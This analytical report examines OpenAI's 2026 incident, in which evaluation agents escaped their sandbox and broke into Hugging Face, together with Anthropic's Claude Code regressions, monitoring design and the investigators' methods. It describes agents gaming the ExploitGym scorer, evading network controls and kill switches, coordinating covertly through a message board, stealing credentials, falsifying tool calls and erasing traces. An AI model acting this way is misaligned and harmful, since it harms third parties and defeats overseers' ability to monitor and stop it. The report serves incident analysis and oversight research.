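Anthropic made the first change deliberately on 4 March, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. Users soon complained, and the company tried making the setting easier to see before it reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. It spent most of that time on a product decision rather than on searching for an unknown fault.

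The second change is a better comparison with 2025. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release. The 2025 compiler fault lasted about nine days on Haiku 3.5 and 18 on Opus 3.

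Only the third change was reversed quickly. An instruction introduced on 16 April to keep answers short also reduced the quality of Claude's code. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company had also ruled out its serving systems immediately, which narrowed the search. It had not managed to do this the year before.

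Anthropic's own use of Claude Code had not exposed the bug. Staff were using different builds from the public, and the bug appeared only in stale sessions (InfoQ, 2026). An internal experiment and an unrelated display change also hid it during attempts to reproduce it. Six months earlier, OpenAI's Codex team had moved all OpenAI employees to the public set-up for its own investigation. Anthropic now promised to have more of its staff use the public version.

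Outsiders had better access to some of the evidence, because users who keep their own transcripts can study them without the privacy restrictions that Anthropic's engineers face. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ reports that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation, although the company did not verify every claim.

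Anthropic also tested whether AI could have caught the caching bug before release by giving two of its models the faulty code change and the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew the change was faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise on sound code.

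## The warnings OpenAI saw before its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing, without being told to, escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and were looking for ways to pass without solving the tasks as intended. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found.

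This incident developed over two months, whereas the coding agents that deleted databases did their damage in seconds. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of it three times before the breach. The main source is a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Its table of key events gives many of the agents' actions to the minute (in UTC, as are all times below), but omits the first two times staff noticed something, which are dated only in the report's text.

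### A message board inside a package server

OpenAI runs its evaluations in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what an agent's programs can reach. Many tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let the agents download packages from Artifactory, a JFrog server program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. The agents shared one set of credentials, which let them write files to Artifactory as well as read them.

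On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but the notes gave them what the company calls a message board. By 26 May some of them had got Artifactory to contact the internet on their behalf, partly using information from the board.

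### What staff saw before the breach

Around 26 May, two weeks after the first note, an internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or report any action that followed.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for machines that will accept a connection. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a way into the network. This reconstruction was correct, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps staff expect a test of hacking skill to set off security alarms, so they consider an alarm explained once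 they have traced it to such a test.

The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised account and scripts that could run commands on the server, which meant someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

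| Warning | Who saw it | Decision | Time before the first leak from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access, around 26 May | An internal team | None reported | About 45 days |
| Port sweep, 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | Leave the evaluation running | 14 days |
| Outage of 4 July, with signs of an administrator-level compromise on 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuild the server and resume evaluations on 7 July | 5 days 9 hours |

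The last column counts to 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to an agent.

### Why the rebuild did not contain the agents

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. It removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator rights, restricted the requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the server rebuild and at most about a day after the evaluations resumed. By 16:01 that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

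The server repair was quick, but the leaders of incident response had misunderstood the problem. OpenAI says they did not realize at the time that the message board existed or that the messages were significant. Colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier, but the people making the decision did not have that information. The rebuild wiped the old messages from the live server. The preserved storage presumably still contained them, so somebody could have read them before the evaluations resumed.

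Knowing about the board would have changed what a sensible leader did next. The obvious remedy for a single flaw that has let some agents take over a server is to fix it, but if agents on separate tasks are pooling their discoveries, they are likely to find another flaw and tell each other about it.

The rebuilt server was still connected to the internet and had another weakness that agents could exploit. OpenAI couldn't patch this weakness because it didn't know about it, but it could have disconnected the server or blocked the agents from using it. It did both only after the alert of 19 July.

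The rebuild returned the server to a clean state, but it also left in place the model that had learned to misuse it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In its timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model, apparently the one behind the intrusion, on 11 June, while the old board was in use. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after probing and exploiting their surroundings, which would have made them more likely to do it again. The agents that started work on 7 July could not read the old messages, but OpenAI notes that those that built the new board ran on a model trained while the old board existed.

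Some evidence that the repair was failing appeared within hours. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then bypassed them. OpenAI later listed these refusals, so some record of them existed, but it mentions no alert at the time. A refused attempt is a useful warning because it shows what an agent is trying to do before it succeeds.

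Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), similarly argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". The measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July support his claim that it added no monitoring. They are all blocks, removals and restrictions, and none would have alerted anyone to a new attack.

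### From renewed internet access to the next alert

No alert reached OpenAI's responders for the next eleven and a half days. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The intrusion began early the next morning. By 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part.

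Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day (the same day, according to Willison), OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The transcripts of OpenAI's own agents would have shown who was responsible, but nobody was looking for the attacker there.

The agents had meanwhile returned to OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens, which let them create administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Key material from this activity remained in server storage that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model, a relative of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found it during a separate evaluation and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the research model after the theft would not have been enough to contain the incident, because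 OpenAI also had to replace the key and clear the storage. It could do neither until it knew about the theft.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. It was a Sunday, just after five in the morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also fallen on a weekend. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after that alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They had also taken control of a machine outside their container and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

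The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, within a day of OpenAI saving copies of files its agents had stored in an account at another company. OpenAI then had the originals removed. The copies contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in there, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

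OpenAI learned of its role about nine days after the first leak and a week after the intrusion ended. It made the discovery because of an alert about an attack on its own systems, which had not contributed to the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, the next person to make the connection might well have been an investigator at Hugging Face.

### Containment from 19 to 29 July

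| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation |
| 20 July | Shut down 6 groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and started wider network restrictions that at first denied all outbound access |
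| 21 July | Disclosed its involvement publicly |
| 23 July | Recorded all work with the research model's family as shut down, and locked away the model files |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic |

OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected servers, database and storage. This time it cut off the agents' access to Artifactory instead of giving them a repaired version, and it later removed the program from that research environment.

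The 29 July entry shows how hard it is to confirm that containment is complete. The 23 July record was wrong because one version was still running, and it ran for another six days while the whole company was paying attention to the incident. A developer with many experimental versions of a model needs a reliable list of where each one is running to stop them all.

### The new response rules

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary uses "should" instead of "could". In the summary, OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated the warnings.

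OpenAI's remedy depends on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system checks an agent's reasoning and tool calls for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on the evaluations in this incident. It now requires them for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

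Under the new rules, the monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In OpenAI's version a person has to order this pause, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes it as automatic. In August OpenAI was still developing a system to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every evaluation of a given type or every run that uses a given kind of agent.

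Responders to the June alert established that it was real and allowed the evaluation to continue. Under the new rule, the staff on call would have had to pause the evaluation if the alert was of the highest severity. But the rule may not have applied, because the alert came from a network security tool and OpenAI wrote the 30-minute limits for its chain-of-thought monitors. The company has promised a separate severity scale for security signals and unauthorised coordination between agents.

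On 19 July, a pause within half an hour of the alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But responders could not have ordered one because they didn't know what to pause. The alert concerned access rights on a server, and they connected it to ExploitGym only later. Chain-of-thought monitoring alerts identify the run, because each comes from a particular agent's transcript. The tools for halting a whole class of evaluations would help when responders know roughly where the trouble is but not which run is causing it.

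### Would the present monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began with the leak at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, by which time there was already plenty for a monitor to detect.

| Activity | Time before the first leak |
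|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access | 3 days 5 hours |
| Agents write on the new message board | 2 days 13 hours |
| Agents run code in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was hosting | 1 day 20 hours |
| Agents find the 14 Hugging Face credentials | 19 hours |

The claim is therefore plausible, and the agents' reasoning was often explicit. In one example OpenAI quotes, an agent considering the attack on Hugging Face wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. The table also shows that the agents found the credentials less than a day before the leak, so a warning more than a day ahead would have had to rely on earlier activity. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the page, or explain why the warning would have come only "more than a day" ahead when agents had regained internet access more than three days before the leak.

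The test may also overstate how well the monitor would detect a different kind of incident. For its review of past transcripts, OpenAI improved the monitor's recall, the share of misconduct it catches, for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. If the deployed version includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the case it had been tuned to detect.

A monitor's performance depends on its false-alarm rate as well as its recall, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly pages staff about one in a thousand. If each of those 100 false pages took the full 30 minutes to dismiss, staff would spend 50 hours a day on them, slightly more than two people could cover around the clock. Staff under that pressure would be more likely to dismiss a real alert.

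A page doesn't stop anything by itself. The probability of stopping an agent in time is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{page in time}) \times P(\text{decision to stop} \mid \text{page in time}) \times P(\text{stop works} \mid \text{decision to stop})$$

OpenAI's claim is only about how likely the new monitoring would have been to page staff. In June, staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and decided not to stop the evaluation. The new monitoring would have given them about a day's warning.

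Outside critics focus on that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. One team had this information, but it apparently had not reached the leaders of incident response. That gap helps identify what to fix, but it is a poor defence, because a company is responsible for getting such information to the people who need it. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

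The critics have the advantage of hindsight. The notes in early May were requests for missing files, and the team that noticed the board later that month saw only one agent using it. A reasonable person could have taken this for a curiosity. The decision in June is harder to excuse, because by then responders had established that agents were communicating and using the server to move through the network. IANS recommends that companies define in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident, including scanning and attempts to get round controls. With such a definition, the on-call staff would not have had to make a difficult judgement on a Saturday.

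Until 5 July, OpenAI had enough evidence to stop the evaluations but mishandled it, so better decisions would have helped. Between 8 and 19 July, its responders had no alert to act on, and a monitor reading the agents' transcripts could have made a large difference.

### Evidence since August

The rules faced a harder test than a repeat of the July incident. On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published them, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

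If that kill switch was one of the halt tools promised in August, its failure is direct evidence that those tools were not yet reliable. A single case can't establish how often they fail, but it does show that OpenAI could not count on the final term in the formula. OpenAI's claim about earlier paging leaves that term out.

*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its models' past activity and notified dozens of outside organisations. On 25 September OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. The agents did this before the new safeguards were in place, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards failed, but it suggests that the warnings of May to July were a small part of what the earlier monitoring could have found.

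OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company had by late October. Its layers range from probes of a model's internal activity to AI agents that investigate suspicious cases before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Simulated attacks are a better test than the July transcripts if the people who tune the monitors have not seen the attacks beforehand. To test the rest of the response, OpenAI would need unannounced drills in which on-call staff are paged and have to stop a live run.

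## Piecing together the Hugging Face intrusion from incomplete records

Nobody had a complete record of the intrusion into Hugging Face. The company had its server logs, OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, and the agents had left some of their scripts on public websites. Between July and September 2026, three groups of investigators worked from these different records. Their accounts agree on the main events but differ on several points, including why the agents attacked.

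### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face credits AI with both noticing the break-in and working out what had happened. A language model sorts the alerts from the company's security tools, and several alerts taken together pointed to a compromise. Staff then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The agents put the actions in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

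The estimate is plausible, but it covers only the analysis. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from Monday afternoon, more than two days after the first leak early on Saturday 11 July. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests its alerts did not do so that weekend.

The analysis also depended on logs that Hugging Face was lucky to recover. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of a longer technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents had been working from a sandbox they had taken over at another company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while shutting them out. Staff matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's own servers. Without the sandbox logs, they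 would have had to infer many of the commands from their effects.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, on 11 July. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so the true number of actions is presumably higher.

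### Why hosted models refused the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models that their developers sell as an online service. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which had to include large numbers of real attack commands and malicious scripts. Hugging Face says the filters can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. An investigator asking what a malicious script does has to submit the same script as an attacker trying to improve it.

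The company therefore used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, so no outside provider could refuse the work or see the stolen credentials mentioned in the log. GLM-5.2 also helped staff decipher most of the scripts that the agents had encrypted.

Investigators inside OpenAI met the same obstacle. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the work METR and Redwood Research did there. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with their analysis until the company gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, access they call crucial.

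Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice about response tools in general, which may not work on real attack material. A company that discovers during an intrusion that its tools don't work loses time while the harm continues, although Hugging Face doesn't say how long its own delay was. Hugging Face adds that it isn't arguing against safety filters on hosted models. Providers could keep the filters and approve known incident responders in advance, as OpenAI in effect did for its visitors.

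### What Hugging Face did not know on 16 July

Six days after the agents found its credentials, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. It wrongly suggested either a hosted model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model without restrictions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters deliberately switched off for the evaluation. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI connected them to the intrusion on 20 July.

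Hugging Face also had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. By 27 July it could say that the only customer content involved was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test.

The logs were less useful for establishing motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been no use to them.

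The evidence for this includes an AI system's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the investigators asked for each agent's main motive, the system's answer was the scorer for roughly 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Hugging Face had therefore identified a real motive, but probably not the most common one. The ranking is uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the AI classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

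Hugging Face's summary also refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and more than half of them joined the attack. To the target, a large group that shares credentials and machines can look like a single intruder.

### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at roughly $400,000.

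They relied mainly on two sources: about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The reassembled entries came to just over 70,000 messages and files.

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were a poor sample because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of board messages, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an author among their roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

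For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the board's location, which produced 1,196 transcripts. This worked much better because nobody had to know in advance what the agents had done. A search for known steps finds only the agents that took them, so an investigator who relies on it will tend to confirm the existing account.

### Estimating when each action happened

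The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for each run, but no timestamps for the actions within it. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct these timestamps. Without them, the investigators couldn't establish which agent had discovered something first or how an idea had spread.

Agents sometimes learned the time in passing, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a dated reply from a web server. The investigators had software extract these moments and used them as fixed points. If step *i* happened at a known time *t*ᵢ and step *j* at a known time *t*ⱼ, they estimated the time of any step *k* in between as

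$$\hat t_k = t_i + \frac{k-i}{j-i}\,(t_j - t_i)$$

Suppose two fixed points are 20 steps apart, one at 10:00 and the other at 10:20. The formula places the fifth step at 10:05 because it assumes that all steps take equally long. If the first step was a program that ran for 15 minutes, the fifth would have happened at about 10:16.

Steps before the first fixed point or after the last one have a known time on only one side. If at least four nearby fixed points lay close to a straight line, the investigators extended that line. Otherwise, they used the approximate start or end time of the run.

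The investigators tested the method by hiding the known time of one fixed point and estimating it from the others, about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 90% were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The investigators point out that this test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because a fixed point usually has another close by, whereas an ordinary action may be far from any.

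For a second check, they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, which proved accurate to within seconds. The other ten lay between fixed points, and those estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten is a small number. If a share *p* of all such estimates were badly wrong, the chance of finding none in ten random checks would be

$$(1-p)^{10}$$

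This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%, so the check alone can't rule out that as many as a quarter of the estimates were bad. The check also included no actions from before the first fixed point or after the last, where the method is weakest and the investigators expect some estimates to be wrong by hours.

Times of this quality are good enough to graph activity by the hour, but they often can't show which of two discoveries made minutes apart came first. One action appeared to happen before the message board existed. The investigators think the transcript was out of order, the estimate was far off, or the AI system had misclassified the action.

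The main dates match OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues put the first leak from Hugging Face at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. OpenAI drew partly on their work, so the two accounts are not fully independent. They differ on how many working credentials an agent had found the previous morning. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues count two. The agent may have found more after its first announcement. Wijk and colleagues do not discuss the difference because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

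### Measuring what was missing

To check how complete their final set of transcripts was, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board, leaving out file fragments. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Author and tool call found | 93 |
| Author found, but the message was written after the transcript ends | 3 |
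| Author found, but a reset had erased that part of the transcript | 2 |
| Likely author found, tool call missing for no known reason | 1 |
| Author of an automatic script found, but not the moment it posted the message | 1 |
| No author found | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, but the accompanying text gives 93 messages with a tool call and six with only an author, which leaves one unexplained. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

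From this sample, the investigators judged that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure. If 99 of 100 random messages have a known author, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 94.6% to almost 100%. For messages with a known tool call, which made up 93 of the 100, the interval is 86% to 97%.

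A sample of the board also misses agents that never wrote there. Agents communicated elsewhere too, including through other parts of the package server, an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the forbidden messages that passed through the package server. Wijk and colleagues consider this estimate consistent with what they saw, but did not investigate it carefully.

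Container resets erased the records of some of the missing activity. An agent's programs run in a container, an isolated environment that can crash and restart from an earlier state. Each restart erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but the messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The board had preserved what the transcript lost, which shows why a second record in a different place is useful.

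The investigators estimate that resets caused the loss of 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Their calculation first gave 7.5%, which they believe is too high. OpenAI removed their explanation of why from the published version to protect its intellectual property, so readers cannot check the lower figure.

Many agents, including all the leading attack coordinators the investigators identified, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but don't know what. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but the records don't show whether anyone meant to stop the agents.

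The surviving records were not entirely trustworthy either. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests. This is a reason to keep a separate record that agents cannot alter. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had obtained administrator credentials for the server by 13 July. The investigators saw no successful deletion of messages, but without transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, they could not rule one out.

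### Limits on what the investigators could ask

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. So the investigators could not examine how the first message boards developed in May or how agents attacked OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did in that last week, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

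They also had to request data rather than search for it themselves, and could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thank OpenAI for being forthcoming. They also say they worried that a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but this influence is a good reason to give more weight to their data than to their tone.

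Commentators were harder on OpenAI than on the investigators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI reflected little on its decisions and safety culture in its own report, and finds the outside report far more revealing. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, focuses on the investigators' reliance on AI, which they warn could weaken their findings.

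OpenAI has since widened outside access somewhat, signing agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. With such access in August, investigators could have run their own searches instead of needing a third visit to obtain most of the relevant transcripts.

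### What public traces added

The third reconstruction, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, was published on 25 September and needed no permission from either company. It began when three people at a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found public short links, which people use in place of long web addresses. The links contained pieces of a script aimed at Hugging Face's network.

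The agents had created almost a million such links. Over two weeks, the researchers collected links from the period of the attack, wrote programs to put the pieces back in order, and recovered more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. They published the collection after removing credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads duplicated ones it had already found. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but not about this list of links. The main news for the company was therefore that copies of the evidence were still public more than two months after the attack. Some contained its credentials, but these were harmless by then because it had revoked its exposed keys in July. Revoking the keys protected it even from copies it did not know about.

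The public also learned from the payloads that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation. The agents kept taking data after a warning that it was sensitive. They also tried to send questions to other language models through Hugging Face and to remove traces of their work.

The last finding appears to conflict with Wijk and colleagues, who found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and only weakly when they did. Both findings could be correct, because a script that deletes a file doesn't show why the agent wanted it gone. The agent may have been trying to avoid automatic checks, which agents often worried about. OpenAI could investigate this by matching the scripts to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The payloads are also limited as evidence because a script may have failed or never run.

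Other outsiders found useful records in places nobody had set up for an investigation. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* used a public repository that had automatically captured some of the payloads. The researchers recovered from these payloads the program agents used to send commands to the machines they had taken over. They warn that their conclusions about the agents' motives are more subjective than the rest.

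In late August, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, who later contributed to the Swarm traces study, searched the open web for unauthorised agent activity. They helped uncover more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language site for programmers in May. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks without disclosing them. A review of the Hugging Face attack alone would not have found them, and the METR and Redwood investigation had excluded events in May from the start.

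### How well AI reads these records

METR and Redwood could not have done their investigation in six days without AI. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. If they averaged two million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 70 working years to read them all. Models could process them in under seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators.

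A model that can process a transcript may still misunderstand it, and in 2025 two research teams measured how often this happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step, which investigators usually need to prevent a repetition.

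Deshpande and colleagues at the evaluation company Patronus AI released TRAIL the same year to test whether models can find every error in a record. Its 148 records are of agents looking up information or repairing software, and people had marked 841 errors in them. A model had to give both the location and the type of each error. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

These scores are out of date because models have improved greatly since. Both tests were also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because people had already worked out the right answers from records short enough for them to read. In more recent work at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, on a real incident. Nobody had the answers, so they could not calculate a score, but they describe several kinds of error.

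Some of the errors were omissions. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The first search for the agents that wrote the 15 messages about the attack found three, but OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts found six. The first search had missed at least half of those it could have found, which gives a rough idea of how much an analysis can miss.

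Other errors were false findings. An analysis agent made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten examples, of which only three to six were genuine. The investigators could check ten passages by hand, but not the whole analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

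Errors of judgement were the hardest to catch. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change, the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too serious. Both analysis agents had adopted the point of view of the agent they were supposed to investigate. A second opinion from the same model is therefore a weak check, because it is likely to share the first one's bias.

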